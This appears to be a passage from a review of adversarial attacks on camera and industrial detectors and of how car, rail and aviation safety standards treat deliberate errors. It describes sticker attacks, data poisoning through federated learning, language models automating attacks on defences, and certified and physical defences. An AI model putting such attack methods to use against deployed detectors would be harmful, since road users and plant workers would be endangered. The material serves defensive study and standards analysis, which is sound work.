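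Adaptive attacks now look easier to automate than Tramèr and colleagues thought. They concluded that nobody can automate them, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts. On ten of the 24 defences they tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best existing tool. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published defences unaided, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Models have since become much better at attacking computer networks, so developers should probably not assume that an adaptive attack needs an expert. Developers can use the same tools to attack their own defences before release.

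### A hardened detector and an attack alarm for cars

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an object detector that changes from one camera frame to the next. A second network turns random numbers into small adjustments to the original detector, producing ten versions of it. Each version receives the image with its pixels shuffled in a different pattern. An attacker who knows the whole design still doesn't know which versions will process the next frame. A sticker that hides a stop sign from one version often fails against others, so the software treats disagreement between them as a clue that something is hiding a real object.

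Running all ten versions continuously takes about 13 times as much computing as running the original detector. On a small onboard computer, this cuts the rate from 67 frames a second to about five. A lighter mode runs only the original detector and a tracker, which takes 1.03 times as much computing as the original detector alone. It generates the other versions when a tracked object abruptly vanishes for three frames. During an attack, this mode averages about five times the original computing and 14 frames a second.

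The team attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Between 8 and 4 metres, the patch succeeded in every frame against the undefended detector. With the defence, it succeeded over the whole approach in 2.5% of frames in continuous mode and 5.8% in the mode that needs less computation. The defence did less well on recordings from an outside security challenge, in which a car with a wider-angle camera drove at 20 km/h. In those recordings, two patches succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames without the defence and in 22% to 34% with it.

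Missing a stop sign in a third of frames may still be tolerable. If a car stores each sign it detects and has five independent chances to detect it, an attack that works 34% of the time hides the sign in about 0.5% of approaches. In Wu and colleagues' closed-loop simulations, the undefended car failed to stop at the sign more often as its speed rose. With either mode of the defence, the car never missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it occasionally missed one with the mode that uses less computation, because fewer frames contained the sign. The same error rate would be more worrying in pedestrian detection, because a car has to keep detecting pedestrians.

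Wu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate on digitally altered photographs from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. This is encouraging, but the defence's developers designed these attacks themselves, as did the developers of the thirteen defences that were later broken. An attempt by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

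The defence also covers only attacks that hide real objects, but on production cars false signs have worked far more often than stickers that hide real signs. In the less resource-intensive mode, the tracker can flag a missing object only if the detector has already found it at least once.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that raises an alarm when someone is interfering with a car's cameras. It compares images from three overlapping cameras and across two successive frames, because interference tends to make them inconsistent. The researchers trained it on three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that add ghost objects. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route in the same simulator. It has 1.1 million adjustable numbers, about a twentieth as many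 as the best competing program, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card.

The perfect score applies only to the three attacks in the training data, carried out by an attacker who does not know about the alarm. It also does not rule out frequent false alarms. The test produced none in 1,780 normal samples, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.17%. For a car that checks 20 frames a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute.

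### Proofs that small changes cannot matter

A proof covers every attack within its bound, including attacks that nobody has thought of. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm footing, can supply such a proof for any classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and p₂ the share that get the runner-up. Then no change smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

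R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign" and the other 1% "speed limit":

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16

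Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof covers every classifier that labels 99% of the original cloud "stop sign". In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the cloud has to move by 1.16 before "stop sign" loses its majority.

The software cannot measure p₁ exactly, so it estimates a safe lower limit from a large sample of copies. *RRISE* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues' method uses up to 100,000 copies per image, which takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 images. That is about 108 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster, but if the starting point is 108 seconds, that would still be far too slow for a car.

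Developers can also design a network that limits how much any change to its input can change its scores. The gap between the two highest scores then gives a certified radius in one ordinary pass through the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the known guarantee of its kind that needs the least computation. It also notes that a certificate of either sort shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for any input within the certified radius.

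A third approach is to search an existing network for any counterexample within the bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that do this, and describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem despite years of effort. The computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Rounding can also cause different software to compute slightly different outputs from the same network, so the organisers put counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the chip in a car when an input is very close to a decision boundary.

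### Does the bound fit a sticker, a laser or a gauge?

A radius of 1.16 is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. Now put a sticker 32 pixels across on a picture 224 pixels across. The sticker covers 2% of the picture and contains 3,072 colour values. If it alters each by half its range, the size of the change is

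0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7

which is about 24 times the certified radius. More copies would not close the gap. If all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the software could conclude with 99.9% confidence that p₁ was above 99.993%, and the radius would still be only 1.9.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system both labels correctly and certifies, falls quickly as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 19% at a radius of 2.0. The design in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reached 24.8%.

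Proofs designed for stickers use a more suitable bound, which limits the size of the altered area but not the changes inside it. The software covers parts of the picture with blank masks, chosen so that at least one hides the sticker wherever it is. If the label stays the same under every combination of masks, a sticker of that size cannot have caused it. Earlier methods of this kind could certify only clean pictures, because when a sticker has caused an error, covering it changes the label and the results no longer match. The method might still recover the right label, but the software in a car on the road could not determine whether the guarantee applied.

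Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, solved this problem by using up to four masks at once. On ImageNet pictures with stickers that had fooled the network, their method recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1% when the stickers were 16 pixels across and 24.8% when they were 32. The earlier method certified none. But a 32-pixel sticker is less than a third as wide as a stop sign that fills half the picture's width, and an attacker could use a larger sticker. The method took 34 hours to check ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each. It also labels whole photographs, whereas a car has to find several objects in one scene.

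Neither bound covers the change a laser makes to a picture. If the laser brightened every colour value in the picture by a tenth of its range, the change would have a size of 39, and a mask would have to cover the whole picture.

The radius of 1.16 covers any false reading from a single gauge, but few industrial detectors would be useful with the noise it requires. If engineers scale each reading from 0 to 1, an attacker who controls one gauge can move the input by at most 1, which is inside the radius. That radius depends on adding noise with a standard deviation of half the full range to every sensor. If the detector can tolerate noise of only 2% of the range, the radius shrinks to 0.047 at the same 99% agreement. On a gauge that runs from 0 to 150 °C, that is a change of 7 °C, so replacing a reading of 90 °C with 60 °C is well outside the radius.

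The certified bound may also take a different form from the attacker's limits. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on the total change to the detector's inputs but tests an attacker with a separate limit on each input. The detector survived more attacks than the certificate required, which the paper describes as a consistency check, not proof that the certificate covers them all.

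A certificate for one image also does not cover a whole journey. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that a change too small to matter at any single step can push a robot far off course over many steps. It calls for certificates that cover whole trajectories. Slightly false positions shared between cars could cause this kind of harm.

### Checks against physical law

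A physical check tests whether a set of readings could all be true at once. If a tank with a floor area of two square metres gains one litre of water a second more than it loses, its level should rise by half a millimetre a second. If the gauge shows the level falling, the gauge or a flow meter is wrong. One attack in the SWaT recording created this kind of mismatch by lowering a level reading by a millimetre a second while the tank was filling.

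Engineers usually apply such rules to live readings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses them to screen training data instead. In federated learning, several plants train a shared detector without revealing their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to that copy. The coordinator cannot see whether a compromised plant has trained its copy to treat an attack as normal. Nijsse and colleagues therefore use a check that rejects a plant's contribution if more than 1% of its training rows break rules such as the tank balance.

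To test the gate, they divided part of SWaT's normal recording among ten imaginary plants and had three of them present old attacks as normal data. With no gate and simple averaging of the contributions, this did measurable damage in 11 of 20 runs. In those runs, the share of targeted attack readings that the shared detector caught fell by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The researchers then let the attackers learn the gate's rules and adjust their data to comply. With the gate in place, these attackers did 82% less damage (95% interval 61% to 102%) than the unadjusted data had done without it.

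Much of that reduction came from adjusting the data to obey the rules, which weakened the poison enough to cut the damage by 59% with no gate. The benefit also depended on the choice of rules. The first five rules missed a ten-hour attack, so the researchers relaxed their criteria and obtained nine. With only the original five, the reduction was 53%. The nine rules might do less well against new attacks, because the researchers chose them after seeing what the first five had missed. The detector was also weak to begin with, catching only about 20% of the targeted attack readings when the three compromised plants took no part.

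The nine rules covered 20 of the 35 labelled attacks on SWaT. On WADI, the rules covered only 3 of 14 attacks. Nobody meters how much water WADI's consumers use, so the program that derives the rules could not find a reliable balance for any tank. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found only three weak rules, and the gate admitted everything.

The gate rejected none of the 25 honest sets of data, but with so few sets, the true rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as 11%. A plant could also evade the gate by submitting honest data for checking and training on something else, because nothing ties the plant's contribution to the data that the gate checked.

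Physical checks on live readings have similar limits, because false data can pass them if it satisfies the power grid's equations. The checks are still valuable because an attacker must take over more equipment to evade them, and because engineers can work out in advance which attacks the meters would expose. At WADI, metering consumer demand might improve safety more than a better neural network would.

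### Designs that tolerate a wrong output

Tests, proofs and physical checks are meant to show that a dangerous error will not occur or will be noticed. Engineers can instead assume that the error will occur and design the system so that nobody gets hurt.

The clearest example is a chemical plant's separate shutdown system, which closes a valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit. If the system has its own sensor and wiring, false readings sent to a learned detector cannot affect it. Engineers can test the system and count its failures without knowing anything about the detector.

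However, the shutdown system must be strictly independent of the detector. If they share a gauge, falsifying it defeats both, just as a shared cause undermines a second detector. A connection to the plant's network can also compromise the shutdown system, since the Triton intruders reached the safety controllers themselves. The shutdown system in this example also protects only against high pressure, so it would do nothing about a leak that the detector had missed.

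Another option is to limit what the detector may command. A car could let its camera system brake at no more than 3 m/s² unless radar confirms the obstacle. A false stop sign would then cause firm braking that the driver behind can cope with. But the limit is dangerous if the camera correctly detects a pedestrian and the radar doesn't. If a car doing 50 km/h first sees the pedestrian clearly at 40 metres, the limit cuts the time it has to start braking and still stop from 2.0 seconds to 0.6. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe was a limit of this kind. It reduced the danger from false alarms but also delayed braking for real hazards.

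Sahu and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about a built-in safety controller. They drove two systems, one with a controller and one without, along a simulated 1,130-metre route and scored each from 0 to 100, deducting points for collisions and traffic violations. When they blurred the camera images about twice a second, the score fell from 100 to 36 without the controller, but only from 74 to 70 with it. Under continuous blur, both systems scored below 2. Even without an attack, the car with the controller drove slowly, made needless stops and ran out of time after 74% of the route. The benefit of the controller is uncertain because the two systems differ in other ways and some attacks appeared to improve the scores.

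### When the safe state is unclear

These designs rely on a protective action that is safer than carrying on. Let q be the chance that an alarm is genuine, M the harm from ignoring a genuine danger and F the harm from acting needlessly. Acting is the better choice if

q > F ÷ (F + M)

If a needless shutdown at a plant does a thousandth as much harm as an explosion, the system should shut down whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1%. On a motorway, a needless stop might do half as much harm as failing to brake for a real obstacle, so a car should stop only if the chance of a real obstacle is above about 33%. Both ratios are invented, but they show why a shutdown rule that suits a pressure vessel may be wrong for a car.

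An attacker makes both parts of this calculation unreliable. We cannot tell from past alarms how often someone will fake one, and an attacker can cause a needless stop where it does more harm than average, such as just beyond a blind bend. If stopping is itself dangerous, an alarm that always stops the car gives the attacker another way to hurt people. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) further develops certified detection, which has the same problem. For the pictures it certifies, certified detection guarantees an alarm whenever a sticker would change the label, but it does not supply the right label, so the car still has to respond to the alarm without it.

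On a power grid, both a missed fault and a needless trip can be dangerous, but engineers can sometimes limit the damage from both. Suppose fixed rules control the fast trips for nearby faults, and a learned detector can block the slow backup relay but cannot order it to trip. If an attacker makes the detector never block a trip, the relay behaves as the zone 3 relays did in 2003. If the attacker makes it always block, the line has no zone 3 backup, which was already the case on high-voltage lines in many regions. Neither result is harmless, and the attacker could pick the worst moment for either, but engineers have experience of both. An attacker could do much more harm through a detector that could trip lines itself.

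A car on a motorway has no comparable arrangement. Stopping in a live lane exposes the people inside to the traffic behind, as it did in the two fatal Tesla crashes of October 2025, whatever made those cars stop. Moving to the hard shoulder is usually better, but to do that the car must detect what is beside it, possibly with the cameras under attack. The taxi in San Francisco pulled over because that was supposed to be the safe response.

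Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to a backup controller with actions worked out in advance, such as parking safely, but they leave this to future work. Wu and colleagues' lower-compute mode warns if it cannot recover a vanished object for some time, then switches off the extra versions to save computing. The warning may mean that an attack has succeeded or that there was never an object there. A developer who relies on a safe stop therefore needs to test the stop itself in closed loop, in traffic, including when the alarm is false and when the cameras needed to pull over are still under attack.

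## How vehicle, rail and aviation safety standards treat deliberately caused errors

Attacking one's own detector takes time and money, so a developer is more likely to do it if a regulator or a safety standard calls for the results. Car safety standards cover different causes of danger in different documents, so whether anyone has to consider a deliberately caused error depends on which document covers it.

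### Three standards for three kinds of cause

If a driverless car fails to detect a stop sign because a camera wire has broken or a programmer has made a mistake, the failure falls under ISO 26262, which *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes as the primary safety standard for road vehicles. The standard covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each malfunction by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how well a driver could control the result. These ratings determine how strict the development process has to be.

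The car may also miss the sign when every part works as designed, because the detector performs poorly in fog. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such dangers. Its examples include systems that cannot perceive their surroundings correctly and algorithms that are not robust to variations in sensor input, which ISO considers particularly relevant to machine learning. Much of the Tempe crash would fall under this standard, because the logs showed no sensor fault and the one-second delay in braking worked as Uber had intended.

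If an intruder breaks into the car's network and alters the camera image, the failure falls under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021). The standard defines risk by an attack's feasibility and impact, so engineers don't need to know how often attacks happen, which nobody can measure. But a feasibility rating is a judgement about how easy an attack is, and it can go out of date as soon as someone publishes an easier method.

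ISO standards are generally voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 legally requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life and to test how well they have done so before a new model can be approved. ISO/SAE 21434 serves as a guide to meeting the regulation. According to NCC Group (2025), the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

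| Why the car misses the stop sign | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| A camera wire breaks | ISO 26262 |
| Fog hides the sign, or its paint has flaked off | ISO 21448 |
| An intruder alters the image inside the car | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Someone puts up stickers designed to fool the detector | Open to argument |

### Is a sticker a cyberattack?

ISO 21448 has two exclusions that might apply to someone who puts stickers on a sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. Feature abuse seems to mean abuse by people who are using the system, and the person with the stickers is not using it. Whether the standard covers the stickers therefore depends on whether they count as a cybersecurity threat even though no one has broken into a computer.

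The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 suggest that using stickers to fool a detector counts as a cybersecurity attack. The standard defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that carry out a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a possible cause of damage to the "cybersecurity properties" of something valuable, such as its integrity, which leads to harm. A weakness is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. None of these definitions requires a network connection or a break-in, so they cover the sticker attack if the detector's output is valuable and the stickers make it wrong.

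Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) used the standard in this way in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. In one of their threat scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes a neural network see an empty road. They rated the impact as high because the car might crash and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, which gave a high combined risk. The feasibility rating does not reflect whether such a sticker would work on a particular car. Most stickers failed in the tests on production cars, so a carmaker would need to test its own detector before it could rate this risk with any confidence.

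One can object that the sticker damages nothing inside the car. The camera accurately records the altered sign, and the data reach the detector unchanged. If integrity means only that nobody has tampered with the data, it is intact. ISO/SAE does not define integrity among its terms, so the wording does not settle whether this narrow meaning applies.

A table in ISO (2022) also gives some support for treating the sticker as a safety matter. The table matches causes of danger to standards, and it assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns two other causes to ISO 21448: foreseeable misuse by other road users, and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, which presumably includes road signs. An engineer could reasonably put the sticker in any of these three rows.

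Researchers have differed on whether ISO 21448 can be applied to deliberate attacks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. It leaves out security on the grounds that the standard excludes hostile attacks. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) instead adapts the process in an earlier version of the standard to attacks on sensors. It treats a compromised sensor as one more limit on performance, so engineers can ask which parts of the system would then fail and which would stay safe.

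The first reading is closer to ISO's text. In a 2021 draft, ISO acknowledged that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour "that needs to be addressed", but said the document did not cover security. On the most natural reading of both standards, the sticker is therefore a security issue. However, the weakness it exploits is a safety issue, because a detector that fails on an altered sign is not robust to variations in its input, whoever altered the sign.

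This has the odd result that identical patterns on a sign can fall to different teams. The safety team has to consider a pattern left by flaking paint or by stickers someone put up as a joke, while the security team handles the same pattern if the stickers were put up for any other reason.

The standards therefore cover the sticker on the road sign. But a company's safety engineers may exclude it because it is an attack, while its security engineers, who spend most of their time on networks and software updates, may not consider road signs part of their job.

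### ISO/PAS 8800 and the assurance argument

ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a vehicle that use AI. It applies when AI carries out a function that affects safety, such as detecting pedestrians, and when AI is itself a safeguard, such as Tesla's detector of impaired camera vision.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the lifecycle in the specification begins with an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI, and a set of safety requirements for the AI system. The sources of these requirements include the safety analysis of the whole vehicle, a definition of the inputs the system should handle, and weaknesses that appear in service. Developers then collect data, train the model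 and test it. After release, they gather data from the road and periodically reassess the assurance argument. If they find a problem, they may have to retrain the model, test it again and get a new approval before redeploying it.

Periodic reassessment is particularly useful against deliberate errors because attackers, unlike fog, can adapt, and a newly published attack can undermine a sound safety argument in a day. A developer who reassesses only once a year might leave a fleet exposed for months, so it would be sensible to reassess when a new attack is reported as well.

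The ISO specification sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project, but does not specify how safe is safe enough. According to its introduction, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would bring the remaining risk from AI down to an acceptably low level, because the applications vary so much and the technology is changing so fast.

Omitting a fixed list of attacks was probably the right decision, because the list would soon be out of date and developers might train their detectors to resist only the attacks on it. But the omission limits what anyone can learn from a company's conformity. Two carmakers could both follow ISO/PAS 8800, even if one had independent attackers test its detector extensively and the other tested only in bad weather. Anyone who wanted to know which of them had considered a sticker on a sign would have to read their safety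 arguments, which companies seldom publish.

The specification covers robustness at some length but deliberate manipulation only briefly. ISO describes the specification's subject as dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. This description does not mention deliberate errors, but it does not rule them out, because an attacker could cause an inadequate output. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft includes redundancy, robust learning, data augmentation and inputs unlike the training data, but no heading mentions attacks or cybersecurity. By contrast, a cross-industry report on AI in safety functions, published by ISO and its sister body IEC, has a separate section on malicious inputs.

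Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, report that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests "adversarial testing" and "robustness testing" as ways to achieve value alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose. Feakins and colleagues, who study language models that control cars, take adversarial testing to mean checking a model for harmful capabilities or for problems in its particular use. Searching for a pattern that hides a stop sign from a detector is also called adversarial testing, but it is a different exercise.

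If a known weakness keeps an AI system from meeting a requirement, its developers may adjust the requirement and deal with the remaining danger elsewhere in the vehicle. For example, they could prevent the car from driving itself in thick fog. That works because the car can check for fog, and nobody is placing the fog in its path deliberately. Developers cannot keep a car away from altered signs in the same way, because the car would have to recognise the alteration that its detector has just missed, and an attacker can put stickers on signs wherever the car is allowed to drive.

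### A stop-sign detector that meets its requirements

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the UK's standards body, gives an example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera-based detector that finds traffic signs for an automated vehicle.

The example starts from the whole vehicle. A safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, and the number of signs it is likely to pass converts that figure into a permitted chance of missing any one sign. Because the car sees each sign in many camera frames, engineers also have to decide how many frames need a correct detection. They then work out how far away the car must detect the sign in order to stop comfortably. The result is three requirements:

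- The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one, apparently in at least 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The distance of 80 metres is generous at city speeds. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², can stop within 80 metres from

√(2 × 3 × 80) = 21.9 m/s

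or about 79 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car takes 5.8 seconds to cover the 80 metres. With ten frames a second, it gets about 58 images of the sign, and the requirement allows it to miss about three of them. Three misses out of 58 are harmless if they are scattered, because the car has plenty of other chances.

The requirement limits how many frames the detector may miss, but not how those misses are distributed. Suppose testers drive past 10,000 stop signs and collect 580,000 frames. The detector may miss 5% of them, or 29,000 frames. Those could be three frames from nearly every sign, or all 58 frames from each of 500 signs. In the second case, the car completely misses one stop sign in twenty, and the detector still passes.

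How accurate a detector must be in each frame to meet a vehicle's safety target depends on whether its errors are independent. As an invented example, suppose a vehicle passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss only one of them, or 0.5%. If each frame's error is independent, a detector that works in 95% of frames will easily meet that target. If the errors all fall on the same signs, it will miss 5% of signs, ten times too many. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a related criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. It argues that the specification assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI, and that they have not done so for cars that drive themselves but may still need a driver to take over.

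Now suppose that someone alters one of the 10,000 signs so that the detector misses it in every frame. A detector that had found the signs in 97% of frames now finds them in

0.97 × 9,999 ÷ 10,000 = 96.99%

of frames. It still meets the requirement comfortably, although every car that uses it may drive through that junction without stopping. So the answer is yes: a system can meet this requirement on ordinary data and miss every frame of one altered sign. An average error can be low while the worst error is total.

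A stricter reading of the requirement would have the detector find *each* sign in 95% of that sign's frames, so missing a sign completely would break the rule. The tests in the example could not enforce this reading. Hawkins translates the three requirements into one figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. This score is an average over a collection of images that does not include the altered sign.

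The images do cover a wide range of conditions. The detector has to reach 0.90 in four levels of rain and four of fog, with four kinds of glare and three levels of light, and with three degrees each of damage and obstruction. That makes

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations. The example asks for training data on every combination that can occur. One picture of each combination for each of the 43 types of sign would come to about 74,000 pictures, more than the 52,000 in the collection. Some combinations could never happen, and the developers fill certain gaps with artificial images. Even so, it is a demanding programme for a simplified example.

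The damage and obstruction categories are the most similar to a sticker. The detector has to work on signs that are severely damaged or half covered, so it would probably cope with most small patches. But an attacker looks for the exceptional patch, and adding random damage to the test images is a poor way to find it. Some of the tests in the example provide stronger evidence than a simple score. For haze, the developers increase the amount step by step and use both testing and formal verification to find where performance drops below 0.90. They could do something similar for patches of a given size, although proofs of that kind are still weak.

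Hawkins warns that the detector might also mistake an advertising board for a stop sign, and that a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. If the detector reports a false sign in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, it has about a 44% chance of reporting at least one over 58 frames. The car's decision software would therefore have to wait for several detections before stopping. Waiting filters out scattered errors, but not a poster designed to make the detector report a stop sign at every distance.

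Hawkins did not set out to deal with attacks, so it would be unfair to call this an error in the example. The example also leaves room for other safeguards. Its detector feeds a database that combines several sources of information, and Hawkins mentions that a system could use its location to judge how likely a stop sign is. A map that records the sign would protect the car from the stickers, as long as the car relies on the map when the camera detects no sign.

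A developer who wanted to cover deliberate errors could add a fourth requirement, for instance that no patch covering up to a tenth of a stop sign may prevent the car from detecting the sign in time to stop, even if the attacker has a copy of the detector. This requirement includes its own threat model and applies to the worst patch rather than the average one, so testers could show that a detector fails it with a single counterexample but could never fully confirm that a detector meets it. ISO/PAS 8800 would allow such a requirement, because developers may base requirements on the conditions that trigger a detector's weaknesses, but nothing in the BSI example would prompt them to write it.

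### Documents that bring safety and security together

Two other documents for automated vehicles come closer to doing so. ISO/TS 5083 is a guide to designing and testing automated driving systems, mainly those that can drive without constant supervision. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) describes a draft that outlines cybersecurity considerations at every step of development. One annex is titled "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". ISO describes it as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so a developer using both documents would at least find the two subjects in one place. The title does not show how much the annex requires, or whether it requires testing the detector itself against attacks.

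UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem with neural networks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously, according to Pavlitska and colleagues. This is an advantage over ISO 21448, because a developer can hardly omit a problem that the standard names without explaining why. The explanation could still be poor, so, as with ISO/PAS 8800, much depends on who reviews the argument and how hard they challenge it.

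### Railways and aircraft

Most of the long experience that rail and aviation have with safety standards concerns software that engineers write to a specification. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, told a European Space Agency conference that many industries are trying to close a wide gap between their safety standards and the use of AI. Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program back to a requirement, but a learned model is derived from its training data, so confidence in it depends heavily on testing.

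Joyce and colleagues, who work for a safety consultancy, recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace, rail and nuclear power, arguing that little of its content is specific to cars. This seems right for the lifecycle, data handling and the assurance argument, but it is less clear for deliberate errors, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other road-vehicle standards, and ISO 21448, on which it builds, leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. A railway or an aircraft maker that adopted only the AI specification would have the same gap between safety and security, and would have to connect the specification to its own security rules.

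The industries also differ in what they can do after an alarm. A train can usually stop, so a false alarm from its learned obstacle detector would often cause only a delay. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers would need to ensure that the crew or other systems could continue safely when the detector could no longer be trusted. An assurance argument that relies on a safe stop could therefore work for a train but not for an aircraft in flight.

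Joyce and colleagues also expect learned models to change every few months or even weeks, whereas older safety software changed over years. Frequent updates let a company repair a vulnerable detector quickly, but the model in service may no longer be the one that was tested against attacks.

### Should safety and security stay separate?

The argument for separate safety and security standards is practical. Safety engineers work with failure rates, wear and human error, while security engineers study what an intelligent opponent would try next, which takes different training and evidence. Separate standards make each group's duties clear, and a carmaker can hire specialists for both. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) describes the established practices in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as key to building a dependable autonomous system. It assigns risk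 from "deliberate impact" to ISO/SAE 21434, but adds that none of the three standards explains how to make a system with machine learning safe.

Separating safety from security also makes it possible to finish the safety case. Engineers can collect enough data on fog to draw a conclusion, but they can never list every attack, so no car would reach the road if the safety case had to cover them all. Separation also lets the two teams work at different speeds. A security team may need to fix a vulnerability within days, whereas a safety team may want months of testing before it changes how a car brakes.

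The argument against having separate safety and security teams is that both can do their jobs properly and still miss the error. Consider a car with a camera and a radar. The safety team calculates how often both sensors will miss the same pedestrian by accident, and does not consider attacks because they are outside its standard. The security team rates an attack on the camera as tolerable because the radar is a backup. Neither team checks how often an attack that defeats the camera would also defeat the radar.

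The same gap can leave the dangers of a defence unassessed. The security team may count an alarm that stops the car during an attack as a success, even though the safety team has not considered the danger of stopping in a motorway lane.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint analysis to deal with such cases. Engineers define the system once, then examine its possible malfunctions and possible attacks together. The researchers analyzed five weaknesses of neural networks this way, and one of them, lack of robustness, appeared in both the safety and the security parts of the analysis. The safety goal was to keep perception robust against manipulation of the sensor inputs, and the security goal was to prevent perception errors caused by manipulated inputs. These goals are nearly the same, which supports the view that people doing two separate analyses would duplicate work or each leave it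 to the other.

In the joint analysis, the researchers assigned the ratings by judgement and did not test them on a vehicle. The safety ratings also fit attacks poorly, because exposure normally reflects how often a car is in a certain situation, such as approaching a junction in the rain, but an attacker can wait for that situation or choose the junction.

In a doctoral thesis on cybersecurity and functional safety, Piatek (2025) reports a potential cut in development effort of up to 66.5% in a case study of a system for motorway driving. The estimate covers only one system and does not measure any effect on accidents. Piatek also proposes a single score for hazards and threats, with weights that depend on the part of the car. Such a score could hide a serious threat behind a low average, so engineers would still need to look at hazards and threats separately.

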